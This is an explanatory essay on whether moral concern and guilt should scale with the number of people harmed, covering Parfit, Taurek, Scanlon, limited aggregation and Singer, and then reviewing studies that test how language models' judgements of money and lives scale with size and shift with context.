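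The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real digital objects and that events in virtual worlds really happen. On this view, shooting a present-day character causes a real change in a computer, but that doesn't make it murder. The change harms the character only if the character has something to lose. Chalmers thinks that whether a simulated being matters morally depends on whether it is conscious, and that a sufficiently good simulation of a human brain could be. He also argues that a conscious being could matter even if it felt neither pleasure nor pain, whereas many other philosophers think a being must be able to feel good or bad to matter morally.

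The player's shot could harm the character only if the character had a life that could go better or worse, either because it had experiences or because it had other morally important interests. The shot would also have to make that life worse, for example by causing pain or ending experiences that would otherwise have continued.

The second condition is easy to miss. If a conscious program played the pleading woman as an actor plays Desdemona, shooting the character might not hurt the program. A program could also suffer while its character looked happy. The animation shows what happens to the character in the story, and a pleading voice is weak evidence that the machine experiences anything, since a recording can produce the same voice.

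### Fitting, useful and admirable guilt

Whether the player's guilt is a mistake depends on what exactly she feels guilty about.

| What she feels guilty about | When the guilt fits |
|---|---|
| Killing a real person | Never in a single-player game |
| Harming the character itself | Only if the character can be harmed and her act harms it |
| Acting from cruelty or contempt for real people | If she really did |
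| Upsetting another player | If she did so wrongly, for example on purpose and without consent |
| Committing murder within the story | Within the make-believe, but not as a judgement on her real conduct |

The last case may be the most common. In Robson and Meskin's view, the player becomes a murderer in the story, so her guilt can be appropriate within it, much as a reader's pity for Anna Karenina is appropriate. Her guilt becomes a mistake if she concludes that she owes someone a real apology.

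Guilt can also be useful without being fitting. If someone offered the player £100 to feel guilty, she would have a reason to want the feeling, but the offer wouldn't make what she did wrong. More realistically, guilt might make her think about violence or practise restraint. The evidence for such benefits is limited. Grizzard and colleagues found that guilt correlated with moral concern, but this doesn't show that the guilt caused the concern.

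That correlation fits better with the idea that guilt can be a sign of good character. Hartmann's more empathetic players also felt guiltier about unjustified violence. We might admire a player who can't bring herself to shoot a character begging for mercy, even if we tell her she would have done nothing wrong.

A lack of guilt is harder to interpret. A player who shoots the woman without hesitation may be callous, or may just see her as pixels, which is fairly accurate. To tell the difference, we would have to see how the player responds when a real person begs.

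## Deciding whether concern and guilt should grow with the number harmed

On most moral views, the number of people who face a harm should affect whom we help, though philosophers disagree about whether many small harms can outweigh one grave harm. Felt concern cannot grow in proportion to a disaster, and it probably does not need to, as long as people do not use it to judge how much the disaster matters. Guilt should depend on what someone has done wrong. The newspaper reader may have reason to feel guilty if he refuses to help, but his guilt should not grow with the death toll.

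### Why numbers should count

Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranger or five others without sacrificing anything herself. In *Innumerate Ethics*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1978) argues that she should save the five because everyone matters equally: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." The same reasoning supports weighing harm in proportion to the number of people harmed, so that 1,000 deaths are ten times as bad as 100.

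Proportional weighing requires aggregation, which means adding up harms to different people to compare outcomes. Parfit thinks we already understand such sums from our own lives. Someone might decide that having fifty minor headaches would be worse than having one migraine because the headaches would involve more suffering. If fifty people each had one headache about as bad as these, the total suffering would be about the same. Such comparisons are rough, both within one life and across different people.

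### Mistakes in moral mathematics

People who accept that numbers count can still make mistakes when many people act at once or when each contribution is small. Donations after a large disaster have both features. Parfit (1984) describes five such mistakes in *Reasons and Persons*.

The first mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. Suppose rising water threatens a hundred miners, who can be lifted out if four people stand on a platform as a counterweight. Four people are ready to go, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If all five go, each is credited with saving twenty lives, so joining looks better than saving the ten. But the fifth person should ask what difference her going would make. The other four would save the miners without her, so if she joins them, ten people die needlessly.

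That question can mislead people into considering only one act at a time. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot changes whether he dies. But both people act wrongly, because together they kill him.

The third mistake Parfit identifies is ignoring tiny chances when the stakes are very large. He uses an estimate that one vote in a large marginal state has a one in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. With 200 million Americans, the expected benefit of voting for the better candidate is twice the average benefit each of them would get from that candidate's victory. An altruist therefore has reason to vote if that average benefit is more than half the burden of voting.

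The last two mistakes are to ignore effects on many people because each effect is very small, or because nobody could notice it. If 1,000 people can each pour a pint of water into a cart shared by 1,000 wounded, thirsty men in a desert, each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint. If unnoticeable effects never mattered, then once a hundred people had contributed, the other nine hundred would have no reason to add their water. Without it, each man would get a tenth of a pint instead of a whole one.

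### The harmless torturers

Parfit also applies the point to harm. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, 1,000 torturers have one victim each. Each torturer turns a switch 1,000 times, and although no single turn makes a noticeable difference, the victim ends the day in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns each of the 1,000 victims' switches once.

| Case | Turns by each torturer | Victims of each torturer | Turns each victim receives |
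|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Old Days | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Harmless Torturers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Single Torturer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

If we call the effect of one turn a unit of pain, each torturer in the first two cases inflicts 1,000 units, and each victim suffers 1,000. The victims are no better off under the new method, but no torturer now makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

A torturer might object that he harms no one, because a pain cannot get worse unless the victim could notice the change. If he is right, the pain after one turn is no worse than after none, the pain after two is no worse than after one, and so on up to 1,000. It seems to follow that 1,000 turns cause no extra pain, which is false. We can avoid this conclusion by accepting that pain can get imperceptibly worse, or by denying that "no worse than" carries over from step to step. Parfit prefers the first option,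 since he thinks someone can mind a pain slightly more without noticing the change. But someone who takes the second can still condemn the torturers, because together they cause severe pain.

These explanations lead to different verdicts when there is only one torturer. His victims are already in pain from natural causes, about as much as 500 turns would produce, and he adds one turn to each. If tiny harms add up, he inflicts 1,000 units and acts wrongly. But he does not belong to any group that causes noticeable pain. Parfit is inclined to think the torturer acts wrongly, but he knows many people who disagree, so he prefers to rest his case on what groups do together. The example of the thousand torturers supports proportional weighing less than it first appears to, because we can condemn them without agreeing that a thousand imperceptible pains are as bad as one severe pain.

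The problem also arises outside thought experiments. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, discusses it in relation to people who suffered allegedly imperceptible harm after the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal toxic leak. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, avoids the puzzle by making each harm small but noticeable, and asks what people may do to defend the victims.

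### Taurek's denial that numbers count

In *Should the numbers count?*, Taurek (1977) rejects the idea that we should save five strangers because they outnumber one. In his example, one man needs all of a drug to survive, while five others need a fifth of it each. Taurek would flip a coin to give everyone an equal chance.

One of his reasons is that "suffering is not additive". Many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone, and if the five die, none of them loses more than David would. Parfit replies that people who add up suffering claim only that the headaches together might be as bad as a migraine, not that they turn into one.

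Taurek's defenders can answer that one person who has fifty headaches endures them all and can compare them with a migraine, but if fifty people have one each, nobody endures the total. This real difference shows that we can understand a sum of suffering across people without having to care about it. But anyone who argues this way must accept that a million people in agony is no worse than one. Apart from Taurek, Parfit could think of only one writer who held this view, C. S. Lewis.

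Taurek also argues that because David may use the drug to save himself, a stranger may use it to save David. Parfit answers that David's permission depends on the life being his own. Someone may refuse to give up an arm to save a stranger's life, but it doesn't follow that a bystander may save one stranger's arm rather than another stranger's life.

*Don't Count on Taurek* raises a different objection, that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices. For example, suppose a rescuer is about to save Ben and Cara. If numbers don't count, she may switch to saving Adam instead, and then from Adam to Ben alone. Each switch seems permissible, but now Cara will die and nobody is better off than under the original plan. Taurek could reply that the rescuer should consider all her options together and rule out saving Ben alone when she could save Cara too. This blocks the objection, but it means that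 whether a rescue is permissible depends on which other rescues are possible.

We also need not choose between ignoring numbers and always saving the larger group, a framing of the debate that Lawlor (2006) questions in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*. Numbers could give us a strong reason to save the five, but other considerations, such as fairness to David, could sometimes outweigh it.

### Scanlon's one-to-one comparison

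T. M. Scanlon wants numbers to count in some cases without adding up harms. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes his example of Jones, who is receiving extremely painful shocks from electrical equipment that has fallen on him at a television station. To save him, rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. Weighing harms in proportion to the number of people affected implies that, if enough people are watching, Jones should wait until the match is over.

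Scanlon's theory implies that we should rescue him at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon calls an act wrong if it would be disallowed by principles that no one could reasonably reject. To find out what people could reasonably reject, he compares their objections one at a time. No viewer's objection to missing part of a match is as strong as Jones's objection to another hour of shocks, and the viewers cannot combine theirs. (Bertram doubts, jokingly, that most people would agree about the match.)

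This comparison makes it hard to explain why we should save two people instead of one, since all three have the same objection to being left to die. Scanlon answers that the second person in the larger group breaks the tie. If the rescuer decided as she would have without him, she would give his life no significance.

Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, finds this answer inadequate. A lottery that gave the larger group a two-thirds chance would also make the second person's presence matter. And the tie-breaking argument gives each person in the larger group a claim of the same strength whether the group has two members or a billion. It is also unclear why several cases of paraplegia can tie with a death, as Scanlon needs, but headaches cannot. Scanlon suggests that only some harms are serious enough to be "relevant" to a death, but Zhang objects that Scanlon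 does not explain what makes a harm relevant.

Zhang's own defence distinguishes the reasons for adopting a rule from what the rule requires. Each person might have a reason of their own, such as wanting equal consideration, to favour a rule that considers how many people are harmed when the harms are serious. We could then justify the rule to people one by one and still count how many are harmed when we apply it. This seems the most promising way to keep Scanlon's approach, provided that people do have such reasons.

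### When many small harms cannot outweigh a grave one

Limited aggregation adds up harms only when they are serious enough compared with what others stand to lose. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) defends a rule of this kind. As Tomlin sets it out in *On Limited Aggregation*, a person's claim to be helped is stronger the more she would gain and the worse off she would otherwise be. Her claim is relevant only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. We then choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims. Under this rule, we should save many people from being permanently bedridden rather than one from death, but save one from death rather than any number from a very minor harm.

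The philosopher Joe Horton raises the main objection, which is that combining two choices can reverse the verdict on both. In *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, Hart (2024) illustrates this with hospital wards. He assumes that one death matches four lost limbs and one case of paraplegia matches four lost fingers, but that lost fingers are irrelevant compared with a death.

| Choice | First group | Second group | Whom to save |
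|---|---|---|---|
| Wards A and B | 1 facing death | 5 facing loss of a limb | Second group |
| Wards C and D | 100 facing paraplegia | 1,000 facing loss of a finger | Second group |
| A and C against B and D | 1 facing death and 100 facing paraplegia | 5 facing loss of a limb and 1,000 facing loss of a finger | First group |

Hart accepts the reversal and tries to explain it. When the hospital combines the wards, the lost fingers compete with a death, which makes them irrelevant. The lost limbs could outweigh the death, but Hart thinks we should first match them against the closest competing harm, paraplegia. The hundred cases of paraplegia easily outweigh the five lost limbs, so nothing remains to outweigh the death. He compares the wards to a football team that wins because its players play well together, even though each is worse than his opposite number.

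This answer is coherent but has a serious drawback, since it lets administrators change whom the doctors should save by linking two decisions. Hart can reply that linking them changes the options, because the doctors can no longer save the five people's limbs without abandoning the hundred facing paraplegia. Proportional weighing avoids the reversal, but Hart notes in another paper that if we always add up harms, even fleeting itches can outweigh a grave harm if enough people have them.

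### One decision, weighed three ways

Suppose a hospital must choose whether to save one person from death, five people from paraplegia, or 10,000 people from a day's headache. Let a death have a weight of 1,000, paraplegia 500 and a headache 1. Limited aggregation uses the same weights but ignores headaches when they compete with a death. For unaided feeling, assume that concern for one victim is proportional to the weight of the harm, and that concern grows with the number of victims to the power of 0.2, which is close to the exponent for spending on lives in the Sussex flood task.

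| Group | Proportional weighing | Limited aggregation | Unaided feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 facing death | 1,000 | 1,000 | **1,000** |
| 5 facing paraplegia | 2,500 | **2,500** | 690 |
| 10,000 facing a headache | **10,000** | 0 | 6 |

Each method leads to a different choice of group. Under both proportional weighing and limited aggregation, three cases of paraplegia outweigh one death, whereas someone relying on unaided feeling would not favour the people facing paraplegia until there were at least 33 of them. The two moral views differ only about the headaches. A supporter of proportional weighing could say that a death is as bad as a million headaches rather than a thousand, but a billion headaches would still outweigh it.

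A strict one-to-one comparison favours the dying person because nobody else stands to lose as much. Unaided feeling leads to the same answer, but it does so because it barely responds to the other four people facing paraplegia.

### Whether feeling should keep pace

In *On caring*, Soares (2014) thinks saving one life would probably feel about as good as saving the world, because the brain cannot produce a feeling billions of times stronger. He writes that his "care-o-meter simply doesn't go up that far", but argues that a stranger's death is no less tragic when it happens far away or isn't his fault. On this view, caring about a billion people means acting as if each of them matters, whatever one feels.

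Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and the risks of AI, sums up the remedy as "shut up and multiply", meaning that we should judge how bad a harm is for one person, then multiply by the number of people. He accepts the consequences that limited aggregation is meant to avoid. In one thought experiment, he would rather have one person tortured for fifty years than have an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye. His advice combines the well-supported claim that feelings are a poor measure of large numbers with the claim that all harms add up, which is one side of the dispute about headaches and deaths. Psychology cannot settle that dispute.

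Multiplication may also leave out special ties. Most people think parents ought to save their own child before two strangers, and Parfit himself accepts that we ought to give our own children priority. In a review of *Reasons and Persons*, Adams (1989) rejects Parfit's case for making morality more impersonal. A supporter of multiplication could give a parent's own child extra weight, but would then have to say how many strangers outweigh the child. It may be better to use multiplication only to compare strangers, which is all the newspaper reader needs when he decides where to donate.

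Uncertainty creates a different problem, because people can rarely tell a chance of one in ten million from one in a billion. A project with a one in ten million chance of saving a billion people would save 100 lives on average, which seems better than saving ten people for certain. But if the real chance is one in a billion, the project would save only one life on average. Treating the chance as zero would be Parfit's third mistake. It is more sensible to check whether the decision changes across the plausible estimates, and to distrust it if it does.

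In *On On Caring*, a sympathetic critic of Soares finds a thriving society of 10,000 people much more appealing than a dysfunctional society of a million. This is a good objection to counting people without considering how well their lives go, but it is weaker when everyone in danger already exists and could lose the same thing.

Even if we should multiply by the number harmed when making decisions, our feelings might still be mistaken. The reader's mild sadness about 4,000 deaths is too weak if sorrow should match the size of the loss. But someone who grieved 4,000 times as intensely as for one death, if that were possible, would be unable to help anybody. It is more reasonable to ask the reader to feel enough to stop and think, and not to treat his weak feeling as evidence that the earthquake matters little.

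### Guilt for distant harm

In 1972, the philosopher Peter Singer argued that ignoring a distant famine is much like ignoring a child drowning in a shallow pond. Nearly everyone agrees that a passer-by should wade in to save the child, even if it ruins his clothes. Singer explains this with a principle: if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. He thinks this duty doesn't depend on how far away the victim is or how many other people could help.

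Peter Unger developed the comparison in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). In one of his cases, a driver refuses to take a man with an injured leg to hospital because the blood would ruin his car's expensive upholstery, and the man loses the leg. In another, someone throws away a letter from UNICEF, although a $100 donation would have kept about thirty children alive. People tend to condemn the driver and excuse the person with the letter, whose help would have cost less and done far more good. Unger thinks this is mainly because the injured man's need is more conspicuous, a difference he considers morally irrelevant. One could reply that only the driver can help the injured man, whereas millions of people could send UNICEF $100. But the children still need the money if those other people do not send it.

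Guilt is fitting when someone has done wrong, and its strength shouldn't depend on the total amount of bad in the world. Singer's and Unger's arguments therefore don't show that the reader should feel terrible guilt about the earthquake. If Singer is right, the reader does wrong when he ignores an appeal he could easily have answered, and some guilt is fitting. How much depends on the good he could have done. If his $50 would have bought one family a tent, he has failed that one family, however many others needed help. If Singer is wrong and giving is generous but optional, the reader can regret not helping, but he has no reason to feel guilty.

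Guilt over harm one has caused is harder to assess. A bomber who knowingly kills 4,000 people does something worse than one who knowingly kills four, and should feel guiltier. But suppose two engineers make the same careless mistake on similar dams, and by chance one failure kills four people and the other kills 4,000. If blame depends only on what people can control, the engineers are equally to blame. Many of us would still expect the second engineer to feel worse. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, and they disagree about whether she should. The harmless torturers are an easier case, because adding only a little to each victim's pain doesn't excuse any of them. Each should feel as guilty as he did in the Bad Old Days.

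Singer's critics object that his principle demands too much. After the reader has given $50, another $50 could help another family, and so on until giving more would mean sacrificing something comparable to what the family stands to lose. Singer replies that an unwelcome conclusion may still be true. He also offers a weaker principle, under which we need not sacrifice anything morally significant, and thinks even this would require affluent people to give much more than they do.

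A better answer is that people may give their own interests some priority. Parfit suggests that a man might be allowed to keep his arm when giving it up would save a stranger's life, but that he ought to sacrifice his umbrella. For most newspaper readers in rich countries, giving the first $50 is more like giving up the umbrella. This priority therefore limits how much they must give, but doesn't excuse them from giving. The number of people helped also still matters, because someone who has decided to give $50 has reason to send it where it will help the most people.

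### What counts as an error on every view

A low sensitivity exponent can reflect a moral view rather than a mistake. Taurek thinks five deaths are no worse than one, and under limited aggregation, 10,000 headaches have no weight against a death. Even changing one's mind when harms are regrouped can be defensible if the regrouping changes which people the doctors can save together, as in Hart's hospital.

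But on every view, it is an error to value the same option differently just because its description changes. If a charity can save the same 1,000 people at the same cost, the reader would make this error by thinking it deserves more money when a newspaper lists ten groups of 100 than when it prints one total. An exponent well below 1 would lead him to do this. Nobody's loss or chance of rescue has changed, so Taurek and Scanlon can't defend his valuation any more than Parfit can.

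Giving less to save a group than to save one of its members is also an error when the total cost and the chance of success are the same. If someone would give $50 to save a sick child but only $30 to save that child and seven others, the lower offer makes no sense even on Taurek's view, since saving all eight is better for seven children and worse for none. The students in Kogut and Ritov's study gave less on average to eight children than to one, but each student saw only one appeal. To show that an individual makes this error, a researcher would have to ask the same person about both.

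## Testing whether a language model's judgements grow with the size of a harm

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can judge the same outcomes very differently depending on how someone asks. In one experiment, when two models saw sums of money one at a time, they rated a sum 60 times as large only about twice as high. When they saw the sums together, their ratings were almost proportional to the amounts. Tests with lives show that names, wording and context can change a model's choices, but they do not yet establish how steeply its judgements of harm rise with the number of deaths.

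### A test procedure

A person asked about one victim and then about eight may compare the two cases. With a language model, a researcher can avoid this by asking each question in a new conversation that contains no trace of the last one. The same model can then judge each case separately, as often as the researcher likes.

A full test could have seven steps:

1. Choose one kind of harm, such as death from contaminated water, and vary only the number of people, from 1, 10 and 100 up to 1,000,000.
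2. Ask for an answer with no upper limit, such as the most a government should spend to prevent the deaths.
3. Ask about each number in a new conversation, then about all the numbers in one list.
4. Repeat both versions with one of the victims named and described.
5. Plot the logarithm of the answer against the logarithm of the number of deaths. The slope of the line is the sensitivity exponent.
6. Offer choices between programmes and check whether the model chooses as its earlier answers predict.
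7. Describe the same 1,000 people as one group and as ten groups of 100, at the same total cost, and check whether the total answer changes.

Using a single harm avoids the dispute over whether enough headaches can outweigh a death, since limited aggregation and proportional weighing agree when everyone stands to lose the same thing. A capped scale would be useless over so wide a range. If the scale stopped at 50, a model that gave a million deaths the top score would have to give one death 0.00005 to be proportional.

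The exponent alone would be a poor measure of the effect of naming a victim. If a name raised the answer for one death by 50% and left the answer for a million deaths unchanged, the exponent would fall by only about 0.03. Researchers should therefore also compare the answers with and without a name at each number of deaths.

In step 6, suppose the model must choose between a programme that saves 100 people for certain and one that has a 10% chance of saving 2,000. The second saves 200 on average, but a model whose concern grows with an exponent below about 0.77 should prefer the first. If a model's ratings give an exponent of 0.2 and it still picks the second, its choice is inconsistent with its ratings. Picking the first is harder to interpret, because the model might favour certainty.

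Saving the larger group should also require action in half of the choices and inaction in the other half. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung and colleagues report that models have a stronger omission bias than people. A model with this bias towards inaction could seem indifferent to numbers whenever saving more people requires it to act. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) uses a questionnaire designed to score sensitivity to consequences, adherence to moral rules and preference for inaction separately.

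### Ratings of money, alone and together

Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, carried out several of these steps with money. They asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12 in a gamble, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). The answers show how a model converts an amount of money into a rating of happiness, but the researchers stress that they are not evidence that the models feel anything.

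Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, rated the amounts in three ways: each in a separate conversation, one after another with their earlier ratings visible, and all together in a list. Each model completed each version 30 times. The table shows the range of exponents across the two models, for gains and losses, and what those exponents imply for larger outcomes.

| How the models rated the amounts | Exponent | Rating for 60 times as much (the range tested) | Rating for 1,000 times as much (extrapolated) |
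|---|---|---|---|
| Each alone | 0.16–0.20 | 1.9–2.3 times as high | 3–4 times as high |
| With earlier ratings in view | 0.34–0.56 | 4–10 times as high | 10–48 times as high |
| All together | 0.87–0.98 | 35–55 times as high | 407–871 times as high |

The last column shows how much the exponent matters, but a rating on this scale could rise 400-fold only if the smallest outcome scored close to zero.

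A second experiment, about stocks that rose or fell by different percentages, produced the same pattern. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 for separate ratings, 0.52 to 0.68 with earlier ratings in view, and 0.98 to 0.99 for the list.

The other eight models rated each amount only on its own. The exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37 across all nine models trained to follow instructions. The tenth model, a version of Llama 3.1 without that training, had an exponent of about 0.07. This suggests that models learn the flat response from ordinary text, though Marks and Vollberg consider the evidence preliminary because they tested only one such model and used older questions.

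Part of the flatness probably comes from the rating scale. A model shown only a 20p win has no information about the £12 top prize, so it cannot judge how much of the scale to leave for larger wins. The fitted curve for GPT-5 nano gives about 21 points to a 20p win and about 40 to a £12 win when each is rated alone. In the list, the same wins get about 0.3 and 18. Showing the whole range brought the ratings into proportion with the prizes, but it also more than halved the rating of the largest prize, so neither rating can be treated as the model's fixed value for £12.

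The list also changed the answer format, and the model may have spread out its ratings because it had to produce forty numbers in a row. The version that showed earlier ratings kept the original format and still raised the exponent, so the new format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Most models also rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash put large wins at the top of the scale but large losses only about halfway to the bottom. People in a similar experiment rated the two about equally. If models treated lives as they treated bets, they would rate saving people as more intense than letting them die, but we can't infer from small bets that they do.

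### Choices compared with ratings

The models also chose between a gamble and a sure amount. Five of the nine instruction-trained models, including GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when its expected value (its average payoff) was higher than the sure amount, and at most 10% of the time when it was lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B followed expected value less closely. GPT-4o mini took the gamble on 54% of trials even when its expected value was lower, and Llama 4 Maverick seldom took it in either case.

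GPT-5 nano therefore rated £12 as about twice as good as 20p, yet chose almost as if every pound counted equally. A choice always puts two outcomes side by side, and the model's ratings also became proportional when it saw outcomes that way, which may explain the apparent inconsistency. Marks and Vollberg also found no reliable evidence that each model's own ratings predicted its choices better than the amounts of money did. Someone who wants to know how a model will decide should therefore test its decisions instead of asking it how outcomes feel.

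All of these outcomes were small sums of money. A model could weigh sums of money in proportion to their size because it was trained on many worked examples of expected value, and still neglect the number of people in a famine.

### Tests with lives

*Narrative over Numbers* (Raiyan, 2026), the largest test with victims, tested 16 models on versions of the Rokia experiment and similar studies, in 51,955 trials. Each model played an independent evaluator for a charitable organisation and decided how much of $5 to give. On average, models gave more to an identified victim than to statistical ones (d = 0.22), but the differences between models were much larger than this average. The effect reached 1.56 in some instruction-trained models, while some models built for reasoning gave more to the statistical victims, with an effect of up to 0.85.

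Raiyan notes that the average is about twice the estimate for people in Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis. But that estimate fell almost to zero when Maier and colleagues corrected it for publication bias. The models may therefore show a bias that people hardly have. They may have learned it from charity appeals and journalism, which are full of identified victims whether or not featuring them raises money.

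Raiyan also reports "perfect quantity neglect", which would mean an exponent of 0. The $5 limit makes this hard to interpret, as it did in the replication by Majumder and colleagues. A model that gave $3 to one victim and the full $5 to a thousand would have an exponent of only 0.07, however much more it would have given the thousand without the limit.

Another method asks models to choose between outcomes instead of asking about donations. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) fitted a utility score to each outcome so that the larger the gap between two scores, the more reliably the model chose the higher-scoring outcome. The paper then calculated exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model treats as equal to one life in another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*,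 by Arctotherium, cites a rate from this work of roughly 20 American lives to one Nigerian life.

These scores cannot give a sensitivity exponent, because they measure how reliably a model picks one option over another, not how much it would give up to get that option. The researchers assumed that utility rises with the logarithm of the number of lives, so going from 1 to 10 adds as much as going from 100,000 to 1,000,000. But a judge whose concern was exactly proportional to the number of lives would also pick the larger number every time in both cases.

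The logarithm also affects how to read a rate of 20 to 1. Suppose that a model's utility for saving N people in a country is:

utility = a × ln(N) + b

Here a is the model's sensitivity to numbers and b is its preference for that country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to the power of (difference in b) / a. With a difference of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 0.1, the rate is about 20. With the same difference and a sensitivity of 0.3, it is about 2.7. An extreme exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference for one nationality combined with a low sensitivity to numbers. That would still be a fault, but a different one from valuing some people twenty times as much as others.

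### Whether the exchange rates are stable

Critics have challenged the rates on other grounds. When one critic reworded the question, GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities became much weaker. Mazeika himself has said that letting models reason before answering brings the rates much closer to 1. Other critics object that a forced choice between two options makes a model answer even if it has no view. Averaging over both orders of the options removes some of the resulting noise.

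In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. The models mostly ranked broad categories of outcome in the same order across tasks, but the exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. If ten lives in one region were worth ten in another for a news article, a shift of that size would make them worth about 25 for a Reddit post. Rewording the question and adding randomness to the answers had much smaller effects.

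It's debatable whether this shows unstable values. A model writing a video script may be predicting what a video maker would say without changing its own assessment. But the distinction matters little to someone who relies on the answer. A charity that tested a model only with bare questions would not know how the same model ranked projects while drafting a grant report.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect what models do. Seven models chose between outcomes that included saving different numbers of people of various nationalities and religions, and their choices were consistent enough to predict new ones with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won. Other models judged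 the work without knowing what was at stake.

Work done for a preferred outcome beat work done for a less preferred one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect differences in effort, since work done after a direct appeal to try hard won 77% of comparisons. So the models' stated preferences about lives did not make them work harder. This may not be a defect, since a good translator takes the same care whichever charity benefits. But consistent choices on a questionnaire are weak evidence about a model's behaviour elsewhere.

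### Compressed numbers

Ratings may stay flat because models represent large numbers as closer together than they are. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) examined the internal activity of small models as they processed numbers from 1 to 1,000. In that activity, the distance between two numbers matched their ratio much better than their difference, so 10 and 20 were about as far apart as 100 and 200. Human perception of quantity has a similar pattern. In models, the pattern may arise because small numbers are far more common than large ones in their training text.

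This compression did not determine how well the models could compare quantities. One model could tell quantities apart about as finely as people can, while another with the same kind of representation could not. Both represented durations and distances in the same compressed way, but performed at chance when asked which of two durations or distances was longer. Changing the activity in the layers with the clearest pattern also had little specific effect on the model's comparisons.

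Compression could still contribute to flat ratings, but it cannot make them inevitable. GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 gave ratings almost in proportion to the amounts once the amounts appeared in a list, even though the list did not change how the models were built.

### Context and irrelevant details

A model can also weigh numbers correctly in one description of a case but not in another. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which the model could break a moral rule to prevent harm. They then added a phrase that stressed the consequences, described the victims' distress vividly, or turned a stranger into a relative, without changing the available actions or the basic outcomes.

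Most of these additions made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models responded most to emphasis on consequences, such as a reminder that the act would prevent greater loss of life. The 132 people in a comparison survey responded most to the victim being a relative (12 points), then to vivid distress (11), and least to consequences (8).

Some shifts may be justified, such as an exception for a relative because of special ties. A shift caused by a vivid description of screams is harder to defend, because the victims would suffer as much without the description. A reminder of the consequences only states what the model could already have inferred, so a large shift after one suggests that its earlier judgement did not fully account for them.

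Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added details with no bearing on the case, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell earlier in the day. Unpleasant details generally made models less likely to follow moral rules. In one small version of Llama, they reduced the probability of the moral choice by more than 30 percentage points on average, even in clear cases. But any added text had some effect on that model, and unpleasant details lowered that probability by at most a little over 10 points more than neutral ones did. The much larger GPT-4.1 often showed no significant effect, so this problem may be less serious in more capable models.

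A test of sensitivity to numbers should therefore include some irrelevant text and several realistic tasks. If the exponent is 0.9 for a bare question but 0.3 in a grant report with an emotional photo caption, 0.3 better predicts how the model will assess grant reports.

### Comparisons, calculation and written principles

A developer who wants a model to weigh numbers properly has at least three options. The first is to have it compare cases before judging any of them. Marks and Vollberg's results support this, but only for two models and small sums of money. The choice of comparisons matters, because a disaster that killed 4,000 people may look minor in a list that includes a famine that killed a million. Using the same reference cases every time would at least make the answers comparable.

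The second option is explicit calculation. Asking a model to think step by step is not enough and may backfire. In Raiyan's experiments, it raised the identified victim's advantage from 0.15 to 0.41, perhaps because the model used the extra steps to elaborate on the victim's story. Only instructions to reason in utilitarian terms reliably removed the advantage. These results fit less well with Mazeika's remark that reasoning brings exchange rates closer to 1, and Sauter and Schirmer found that reasoning made little difference to their results. The effect of reasoning seems to depend on what the model reasons about.

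Removing a named victim's advantage does not alone make a model more sensitive to numbers. People who learned about the effect in Small and colleagues' study became consistent by giving less to Rokia, and a model might do the same. It is safer to tell the model to write down the number of people, the harm to each and the chance of success, then multiply them, with a check that the answer changes when the number of people does.

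The third option is to write the principle down. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company uses in training its Claude models, lists factors that affect how much weight a possible harm should get:

- how likely the harm is
- how much difference Claude's action makes
- how severe and reversible the harm is
- how broad it is and how many people it affects
- whether Claude causes it directly
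- whether those affected consented
- how responsible Claude is for it
- how vulnerable the people involved are

The list treats the number of people affected as relevant but does not say how much weight to give it. It says wide-scale harms are "generally worse than local or more contained ones", which is consistent both with limited aggregation and with multiplying the harm to each person by the number of people. The list also includes direct causation and responsibility, which can justify treating two equally large harms differently. A tester should hold these factors constant before concluding that a Claude model neglects numbers.

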